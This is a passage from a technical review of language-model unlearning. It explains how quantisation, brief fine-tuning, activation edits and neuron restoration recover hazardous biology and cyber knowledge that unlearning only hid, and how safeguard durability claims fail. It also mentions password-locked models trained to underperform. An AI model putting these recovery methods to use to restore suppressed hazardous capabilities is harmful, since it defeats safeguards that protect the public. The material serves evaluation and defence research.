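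The adapters had also suppressed less to begin with, and other evidence suggests that low rank isn't the underlying weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 8 to 64, using four losses, including NPO and RMU. In every case, unlearning mostly changed the main directions of the model's activations, and relearning reversed the changes in those directions most.

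A detachable adapter is useful in a hosted service because the provider can choose whether to apply it to each request. The server runs the base weights for everyone and adds the adapter's correction only for users who should get the suppressed model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the correction adds less than 1% to the number of multiplications.

The provider could offer four levels of access from a single set of base weights by training one adapter for biology and another for cybersecurity. A vetted virologist would get the model with only the cybersecurity adapter on. The provider would need to test each combination, because adapters trained separately can interfere. An error in the access system would expose the full capability, so both adapters should be on by default.

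ALTER is suited only to models whose files are kept private. Its router changes the correction from token to token, so the adapters can't be merged into one fixed set of weights, and anyone who had the files could run the model without them.

### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Developers and users often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantisation. A common method divides the weights into groups and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of its group's step size. With N bits, the step size is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1).

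Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. Quantising to 4 bits then gives a rounding step of 0.8/8 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning raises that weight to 0.34, it still rounds to 0.3, and quantisation erases the update. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625. The original weight rounds to 0.31875 and the updated one to 0.3375, so most of the change remains.

An update smaller than the rounding step can still change a weight's rounded value if the weight is near a rounding boundary. The same update of 0.02 would move a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, changing its rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4. If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, this update changes the rounded value of about one weight in five. An update a hundred times smaller than the step changes about one in a hundred, and the other weights round to the same values as they would have without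 unlearning.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much knowledge rounding the weights can bring back, using the MUSE benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. Models trained with a retain term and either gradient ascent or NPO kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that average to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

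After 4-bit rounding, one unlearned model's score on questions about the news articles rose from 27.1 to 50.9, compared with 54.4 for the original model after the same rounding. More elaborate rounding methods gave similar results, and RMU also failed this test. Since rounding doesn't teach a model anything about the articles, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Someone who downloads an open model and compresses it to fit on a laptop could therefore restore a suppressed capability by accident.

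Abitante and colleagues proposed LoRA as a remedy. Unlearning with full fine-tuning usually uses a very small learning rate, around 0.00001, to protect the rest of the model. Adapters can be trained at rates of 0.0001 or more, and the scaling factor can enlarge the weight changes further, so more of them should cross a rounding boundary. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on both MUSE collections, with adapters in all linear layers, and merged the adapters into the model before rounding so that their changes would be rounded too.

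The table compares some of their results at full precision and after rounding to 4 bits. "Matching" is a retain term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

| Collection and loss | Weights trained | Forgotten text copied (lower is better) | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Retained facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, original model | none | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
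| Books, NPO with retain loss | all | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| Books, NPO with retain loss | adapter | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| Books, gradient ascent with matching | all | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| Books, gradient ascent with matching | adapter | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| News, original model | none | 56.9 → 46.4 | 63.7 → 55.1 | 55.2 → 49.7 |
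| News, gradient difference | all | 52.2 → 42.1 | 57.0 → 48.2 | 49.6 → 40.1 |
| News, gradient difference | adapter | 46.5 → 40.2 | 52.1 → 48.2 | 47.8 → 44.8 |

The adapter models kept more of their useful knowledge after rounding, by as much as 7.9 points with NPO on the books. With gradient ascent and matching, the adapter also removed every measured trace of the forgotten facts, and rounding didn't restore those facts.

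However, the study is weak evidence that LoRA prevents recovery, because its fully fine-tuned models recovered little. Their scores on forgotten material mostly fell after rounding, as the original model's did. On the news articles, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning had suppressed much with gradient difference before rounding. With NPO on the same articles, LoRA suppressed less than full fine-tuning, with copying scores of 46.4 and 26.9 respectively at full precision.

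The benefit may also come from larger updates rather than from low rank. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001 without adapters and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. For gradient ascent with matching on the books, the copying score stayed at about 16 after rounding, whereas with the ordinary method it rose from 23.8 to 75.6. However, the score for facts the model was meant to keep fell from 46.5 to 35.5 after rounding. When they applied the higher rate to all the weights, several models lost nearly all of this knowledge even before rounding.

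Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, also avoided adapters. They argue that ordinary unlearning works only within a narrow range of weight values, and that rounding moves the weights out of that range. During training, their method imitates the rounding of sensitive weights and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For NPO with a retain loss, it lowered the 4-bit score on forgotten news from 51.4 to 34.3, but the score for retained news also fell, from 48.2 to 37.2.

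A provider hosting a model can protect an adapter from rounding by storing it separately at full precision and compressing only the base weights. The separate adapter adds little to the total size. The compressed base differs slightly from the one the adapter was trained on, so the provider still has to test the compressed model with the adapter.

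## What the training changes inside the model

If rounding a model's weights brings knowledge back, that knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge directly by comparing the model's activations and weights before and after training. They want to know whether training removed the computation that produces an answer or added something that interferes with it.

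### Early evidence from small models

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models on tasks with a known procedure, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. Because they knew what a model had to compute, they could check whether it still performed that computation after fine-tuning on a different task.

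Researchers have used pruning and probing to test whether a fine-tuned model keeps an ability it no longer shows. Pruning deletes selected parts of a network. If deleting a few neurons makes the model do its original task again, those neurons must have been blocking an ability that the rest of the network still had. Probing trains a simple classifier to read the answer to the original task from the model's activations. A successful probe suggests that the model still computes the answer without reporting it, although the classifier may have computed the answer itself from simpler information in the activations.

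Jain and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models further on tasks that needed the old capability. The capability returned within a few gradient steps, too few for the models to have learned it again. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal change, which they called a "wrapper", on top of them.

The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the result was only a reason to look for wrappers in unlearned language models. There is some evidence that fine-tuning leaves a simple mark in large models too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from them. If unlearning leaves similar traces, anyone with the versions of a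 model from before and after unlearning could find out what the developer tried to suppress.

### The vector that RMU adds

RMU trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a long random vector. An informal investigation in 2024 compared Zephyr-7B before and after RMU on hazardous prompts. The two models' activations were similar up to the layer where RMU computes its loss. From that layer on, they pointed in very different directions, and the unlearned model's activations were much longer. Roughly, the unlearned model was adding one large vector to its activations whenever the text was hazardous.

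When the researchers stopped the model from adding this vector, its text became coherent again but was not always correct. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one, the unlearned model produced almost nothing but blank lines, and the repaired model wrote that no such mutation was known. On WMDP, the repair recovered about 71% of the points lost to unlearning in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. If the same shares applied to the scores that Li and colleagues published, the repaired model would score about 54% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity.

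RMU may also remove some knowledge, which would explain why recovery was only partial. RMU changes what certain neurons contribute to the activations. If those neurons used to help with answers about viruses and now only add noise, cancelling the noise doesn't restore their old contribution. Tests of this explanation were inconclusive.

A gap that remains after one repair is weak evidence that the capability was removed, because a better repair may close it. Łucki and colleagues fully restored an unlearned model's biology score with an intervention that didn't change its weights.

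Other unlearned models may suppress knowledge by refusing to answer. Chat models often refuse through a single direction in their activations, and unlearning might simply strengthen that direction on hazardous questions. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested this on six models that had been unlearned on WMDP biology with methods including RMU, NPO and gradient difference. Only one, trained with ILU-RMU, had a clean refusal direction, and removing it lowered the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%. The other five apparently don't rely on ordinary refusal.

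### Testing 23 unlearned models

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) is the broadest study of these mechanisms. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

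As part of their evidence, Shone and Dunlap scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. The standard test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, and the second method compares the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer. A model can lose the link between a fact and the right letter and still assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the text of the wrong ones.

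This measure depends on the order of the four probabilities, not their size. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.02 and the others have 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001. If unlearning divides all four by a thousand, the model will almost never write the right answer but will still rank it first.

The news site Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap tested 23 checkpoints on 1,987 questions. On the standard test, accuracy had fallen towards chance. On the second measure, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. Inc. Russia, a business publication, gives the same count.

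A model choosing at random among four answers would rank the right one first about 25% of the time, so more than half is a strong sign that knowledge remains. The true baseline is probably higher than 25%, because a right answer can rank first just for having more natural wording, and the original model may have got some of its questions right for that reason. A model that had never learned the material would provide a better baseline.

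Cybersecurity is also a noisy subject to test in small models. Zephyr-7B scored only 44% before unlearning. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, Zephyr-7B knew about 25% of the answers and guessed another 19% correctly. More than two fifths of its correct answers would then have been lucky guesses, with no underlying knowledge for unlearning to hide or remove.

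The study covers one subject, and its questions test separate facts. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap did not test whether the models could give practical help with a cyberattack, and they did not examine Anthropic's commercial models.

Tests that don't look inside the model support the same conclusion. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests, but the forgetting proved less secure when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. Deeb and Roger used further training instead, and report in their summary, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, that no technique they tested removed a significant fraction of the information.

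### Disrupting the computation

Shone and Dunlap traced how the different methods lower the score by looking at individual neurons in the MLP blocks. For each token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and multiplies a fixed vector by it. The block adds up these products and passes the sum on:

MLP output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, or how strongly it responds to the text, and w_i is the neuron's vector, which is the same for every text. The model adds this output to a running total, called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Unlearning can change a neuron's activation, its vector, or both.

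In the first pattern, certain neurons respond far more strongly to cybersecurity text after training. Infobae reports that their activations grew by a factor of 20 to 100 on such text and stayed weak on other text. The extra signal disrupts how the model computes its answer but does not erase the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, in this case the subject of cybersecurity.

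A large added vector can hide information without deleting it. Suppose the useful part of the residual stream has length 1, and the affected neurons add a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. In models such as Llama, each later block first rescales its input to a standard length, which leaves the useful part at 89% of that length. If unlearning makes the added vector 50 times as long, the useful part shrinks to 4% of the standard length, so the later layers still receive it, but very faintly.

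The methods that score best on the standard test show this pattern. RMU's loss directly trains the model to produce such a disturbance, which fits the evidence from Zephyr-7B.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives figures for two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT (also the name of the first version of RMU). Both methods shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

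Given these figures, the count of 14 out of 23 may understate how many models kept the knowledge. Before the repair, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions. If the two measurements used the same questions, these models were among the nine that seemed to have lost most of their knowledge, yet much of it was still there. The disturbance can evidently disrupt the ranking of whole answers as well as the choice of a letter.

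### Blocking the answer near the output

Models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to make a safeguard hard to undo with further training) show the second pattern. The answer seems to form in the middle layers, much as it did before unlearning, and the last layers then suppress it.

The difference may come from where each method computes its loss. RMU usually does so at an early layer, so it can't make changes near the output. Gradient ascent and NPO penalise the probability of the final output, so a change near the output can lower their loss while the earlier computation stays the same. This would explain the late suppression, but not every output-level loss necessarily works this way.

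The damage in the second pattern is also less selective. 凤凰网 reports that training amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text by 3 to 50 times, and by several hundred times with TAR. Infobae also reports that the harm extended to text outside cybersecurity. This agrees with Zephyr-7B's benchmark results, where NPO and SimNPO lowered MMLU scores more than RMU did. So the method that preserves the most general ability can be one that hides the knowledge behind a trigger.

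### Restoring a few neurons

In some checkpoints, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and correct answers that the training had pushed down ranked first again. Restoring a comparable group of neurons chosen at random had almost no effect, so the result depended on those particular neurons and not on slightly undoing the training as a whole.

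These few dozen neurons are more likely to have been part of the mechanism that hid the answers to the security questions than to have stored them. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see how many it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. If breaking one fact can take more than a hundred neurons, a few dozen could hardly store the answers to a large set of questions.

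In the same study, altering the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made it name Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The model didn't refuse or produce gibberish. A fluent wrong answer can therefore accompany real damage to the stored fact, although output-level unlearning can produce similar answers while the fact remains.

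Removing a fact precisely is hard because the neurons that help the model recall it also contribute to other facts. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to suppress knowledge about cracking passwords could also damage an answer about the Bible.

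Neurons like this one are still easier to interpret than earlier research had suggested. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. The "John" neuron responds to different subjects but adds the same name each time. Researchers can therefore learn more from what a neuron adds than from a list of texts that activate it.

### What adapters reuse

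Shone and Dunlap also looked inside models fine-tuned with LoRA, although the adapters added hidden behaviours rather than suppressing hazardous knowledge. They found that fine-tuning reuses neurons that already had their functions after pretraining. A low-rank correction can therefore change behaviour substantially by making these neurons more or less active, without building a new mechanism.

Researchers tested whether this helps an auditor who doesn't know what the training was for. According to 凤凰网, they used 68 adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 as clean controls. Some of the models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, so they contained information that was missing from their replies.

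The auditor, an AI model called Claude Opus 5.5, identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the fine-tuned model's outputs, 61% when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had readings from individual neurons as well. Claude also graded the audits against descriptions of the training, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement. Developers checking an adapter trained for unlearning would face a harder task, because they have no complete list of what the model might still know.

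### Why a benchmark can favour hiding

The WMDP questions are not part of the forget set. A method that erased only the facts in the forget set's documents would leave whatever the model had learned about hacking from other sources, so the model could still answer many of the test questions. A trigger that disrupts the computation on any cybersecurity text would lower the score on all of them.

Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap similarly conclude that a technique that really erased the hazardous information might not do well on current tests. They also suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget set doesn't cover. Inc. Russia notes that the study doesn't prove complete removal impossible, since its results concern particular models and methods. But a developer who picks a current method by its WMDP and MMLU scores alone is likely to end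 up with one that hides the knowledge.

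## Whether the capability comes back under further training

Training an unlearned model further directly tests what it still holds, but the result is easy to misread. If a model answers virology questions after being trained on virology papers, the training may have uncovered knowledge already in the weights or taught the subject again. A model that recovers within a few steps probably kept some of the knowledge, but what counts as few is hard to judge without a comparison model that never learned the material. Slow recovery doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because some safeguards only slow the training down.

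### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by testing the model on facts they leave out of the further training. They start with facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, train the unlearned model on T, and test it on V.

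Training on T can't teach the model the answers in V, because they can't be inferred from T. But it can undo a general tendency to withhold or garble such answers. The developer applied the same unlearning to both sets, so whatever blocks the answers in T probably blocks those in V too, and training that removes the block for one set tends to remove it for the other.

Suppose a developer uses unlearning to try to remove 100 dates from a model, and a researcher tests the model on 20 of them with four-option multiple-choice questions. The original model gets 16 right. After unlearning, it gets 5, the number expected from guessing. The researcher then trains it on the other 80 dates, and it gets 15 of the 20 right. A model that guessed would do that well only about four times in a million. Since the 80 dates contain no information about the other 20, the model must still have had most of those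 answers in its weights after unlearning. If unlearning had removed them, the same training would have taught the model to answer confidently in the right format, but it would still have got about 5 right.

The argument holds only if the facts are independent. If they are, training on T should do little to improve the accuracy of a model that never learned either set on the held-out facts. Deeb and Roger ran this control on randomly generated birthdays for randomly generated names. They reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out birthdays, not far above guessing.

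They also give a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the right answer to a question, for instance whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer by reasoning from general knowledge.

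Nobody can compute this quantity for a large language model, so accuracy on V serves as a proxy. High accuracy means that the weights held the facts. The weights may also have held them when accuracy is low, because a different training run might have brought them out.

### What came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama-3-8B. Three of their four datasets cover things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories that share little information, and a subset of WMDP without the questions that test skills or rely on the same facts as others. The fourth is the random birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. For each dataset, they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157.

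They applied gradient difference, RMU and a targeted method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used ordinary prose for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test, so that they would not count a fact as removed when the model had lost only one way of stating it. For the main comparison they kept only models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by 5% or less.

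RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level. Deeb and Roger measure this recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on these facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining the original model too is a sensible precaution, because practice with the question format can raise a score by itself.

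The recovery rate does not correct for lucky guesses, however. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 70.4% after further training, the recovery rate is 88%. A model that had lost every fact and guessed among four options would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. Counting only the points above chance, the unlearned model recovers about 83% of what the original knew, which still suggests that unlearning removed little of it.

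Deeb and Roger also tried stronger unlearning. They applied RMU to the historical dates with so little weight on the retain set that accuracy on that set fell to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the dates. So the need to protect other abilities does not explain why these methods fail to remove facts. They also ran the test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

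The random birthdays are an exception. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing would give roughly that rate if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so these two methods may really have removed them. An early version of the dataset gave the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. Based on this one dataset, Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. If so, TOFU may make a method look more thorough than it would be on hazardous knowledge from pretraining, because TOFU's invented authors also enter the model through fine-tuning.

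To test whether retraining can reveal facts known to be hidden in a model, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the rest, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays chosen for suppression and was 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%. Retraining can therefore reveal selectively hidden facts, although a model built for this experiment may not resemble one in which facts remain hidden after ordinary unlearning.

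The test could still miss facts that a model hides separately, each in a different part of the network, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then not bring back the others. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which a researcher can't divide into two halves such that learning one doesn't help with the other. The test therefore can't show whether a model has lost the ability to write a working exploit.

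In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to use a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a weaker model otherwise. Because they knew the skill was there, they could test whether further training would recover it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to make the model use the full skill without the password, and training on one skill could also unlock others. This was an easier case than unlearning, because they had taught the models when to use a skill and had not tried to erase it. The results suggest that a short round of fine-tuning is a good way to test for dangerous capabilities that a model has but isn't using.

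### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made the broadest comparison of how well unlearning holds up. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each training run. Adding one model published by other researchers gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model itself: two perturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights and three fine-tuned it.

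The table gives the best version from each method, judged by how much hazardous knowledge it suppressed and how much general ability it kept. Each of the two middle columns gives the highest biology score that any attack of that kind achieved.

| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
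| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |

Tampering returned seven of the eight models to between 57% and 71%. The TAR model reached only 36%, but it could barely write fluent text and scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and Che and colleagues report that 16 steps were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

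Some models that did well on the standard tests still regained the suppressed capability after tampering. Che and colleagues combine those tests into a single score, where 0 is the original model and 1 is a model that scores at chance on hazardous questions and has lost nothing else. Circuit breakers (0.96) and ELM (0.95) scored highest, but tampering restored all of the biology score that ELM had removed and most of what circuit breakers had removed.

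This benchmark alone can't rule out that some of the fine-tuning retaught the models biology, because two of the three fine-tuning attacks used biology papers. But it is more likely that the knowledge was still there and hidden. Sixteen steps is very little training for a subject that a model first learned from a vast collection of text, and Deeb and Roger's result on held-out facts, for several of the same kinds of method, also supports this explanation.

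The benchmark is useful even to a developer whose users can only type prompts, because the developer can't test every prompt that might bring the capability back. Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to fine-tuning and to perturbed activations also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more of the capability than the best of the five prompt attacks. A short fine-tuning test can therefore give a pessimistic estimate of what future prompts might recover. Fine-tuning also took less computation than the leading prompt searches.

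The eleven attacks overlap a good deal. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well they worked. A developer who reports that a model withstood ten similar attacks may therefore have much less evidence than ten different attacks would provide.

Prompts alone recovered little hazardous biology knowledge here, but they have recovered more of other material. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a language model to repeatedly reword questions about two invented authors. They put these questions to a small Llama model that had been trained to forget the authors with NPO, SimNPO, RMU or a related method. An automated judge found at least part of the answer in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. The judge agreed with a human on seven of ten audited replies. The study, which Microsoft Research presented on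 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, tested resistance to prompts, not to further training.

### Why claims of durability tend to be too strong

A claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning covers every way of fine-tuning the model, but the evidence comes from the few ways that somebody tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how such claims can fail in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-examined two safeguards designed to resist relearning, representation noising and TAR, using the models that the original researchers had released and only the kinds of attack that those researchers had said the safeguards could withstand.

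Chance strongly affects whether further training restores a capability. The original test of representation noising used the same order of training examples every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as one without the safeguard. In the original evaluation of TAR, two attacks failed and a third raised the biology score on WMDP to about 45%. Over five repeats, the best run of each of these attacks passed 60%, close to the score before unlearning.

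A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence. If an attack has a 30% chance of working each time, one attempt will probably fail, but five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. An attacker who has the weights can try repeatedly and keep the best result, so testers should do the same.

Seemingly minor details also changed the outcome. The same attacks worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training library instead of the original researchers' own code. An attack on TAR that sometimes failed succeeded consistently after a small change to the training schedule. Neither change required new ideas from the attacker, and a developer can't account for all such variations in advance.

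The test format can also hide knowledge that a model still has. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology under the standard scoring by answer letter. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its answers from the full reply, it scored above 45%. This showed, without any change to the weights, that the model had kept much of the knowledge. A later version of TAR did not have this weakness.

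An average over many attacks can also mislead by hiding the few that work. The TAR paper's main table reports the mean result over 28 fine-tuning attacks, 20 of which used the same biology data with different settings. The two attacks that trained a LoRA adapter largely broke the safeguard, but they made up only a fourteenth of the average. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy and two raised it to 65%, the mean would be 27.9%, which looks like success, but anyone who used either of those two attacks would get a model at 65%. For a capability that one attacker could use to cause great harm, the worst case matters more than the mean.

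Qi and colleagues also trained the protected models on text that lacked the information the defenses were meant to remove. Such training shouldn't restore information that a model has really lost. Training the TAR model on the biology texts it was supposed to retain largely restored its score on hazardous biology. For the model protected with representation noising, training on 100 harmless examples restored much of its compliance with harmful requests. The TAR result is stronger evidence that the model kept the information, because the representation noising test measured compliance, which can return without the model recovering any lost facts.

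Some tests err in the opposite direction and find knowledge that may not be there. In a soft token attack, the attacker feeds the model vectors that don't correspond to any word, and adjusts them until the model produces the wanted text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these attacks inadequate for auditing unlearning. In any attack of this type, the attacker uses the right answer to adjust the input, so the input itself may give the model the answer. Che and colleagues guard against this by requiring each attack to work on any question, and Deeb and Roger by testing only on facts that the attacker never had.

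Shankar and colleagues find that no standard evaluation reliably separates suppression from real forgetting, and that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights, knows which method the developer used and adapts to it. Until such tests exist, a developer could more usefully make a narrower claim, stating which kinds of training a model withstood, how much of each, and over how many attempts. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes, where one common certificate means only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

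### When the provider can unlearn again

Most of these results assume that the attacker is the last to change the model's weights. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, had in mind a hosted service, where the provider can run unlearning again after a customer fine-tunes the model. On this view, fine-tuning may undo the unlearning, as long as the method works when the provider runs it again.

Unlearning after the customer's training has an advantage over other defences. Because the provider treats every customised model the same way, it doesn't need to work out which customers mean harm or inspect their data for disguised hazards. The method can also address knowledge that the original model never had. Li and colleagues point out that a customer can put hazardous material back into a model whose developer had filtered it out of the pretraining data, and that unlearning afterwards gives the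 provider a chance to suppress it.

Unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning works only if the provider applies it after all of the customer's training. The provider has to apply unlearning to every customised model and test it again before anyone uses it, then repeat both steps after each further round of training. The forget set has to cover what the customer added, which is harder when the new material differs from what the provider expected. Unlearning also has to work on a model that a customer may have trained specifically to make it fail, a case that the original RMU experiments did not examine.

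Even when customers can only send prompts, the suppression must withstand those prompts. Results vary with the method and the material. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, the best prompt attack raised the biology score of the model suppressed with circuit breakers only from 26% to 28%, which would be a good result for a hosted service, but it raised the score of the model suppressed with ELM from 24% to 38%. Gupta and colleagues recovered most of the facts about their fictional authors with prompts alone. A provider can also monitor requests and block accounts, so it doesn't have to rely on unlearning alone.

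The reply doesn't apply to models with open weights, or to a hosted model whose weights have been stolen. The thief can fine-tune the model without any unlearning afterwards, and the results would probably resemble those of the recovery experiments.

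## Training so that the capability is hard to relearn

A few steps of fine-tuning can undo ordinary unlearning, so some newer methods simulate relearning during training and penalise its success. Others make only changes that relearning reverses slowly.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates the attacker's fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first applied ordinary unlearning, using a loss that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, then ran a second stage with two nested loops.

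The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. Along the way it measures, on other hazardous text, how far the capability has returned. The outer loop uses these measurements to adjust the original weights so that a similar attack would recover less. It then discards the copy and starts again. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that

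minimise λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack that started from θ, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text. L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When it was the negative of the attacker's own loss, an obvious candidate, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few simulated steps and then fell back, so an attacker who trained for slightly longer would have succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With this loss, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

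The exact outer-loop update to θ depends on how a small change in θ alters the weights at the end of the attack. A single attack step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. The derivative of the result with respect to θ is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a 64-step attack, the full derivative is a product of 64 such factors, which is impractical to compute for a model with 8 billion weights.

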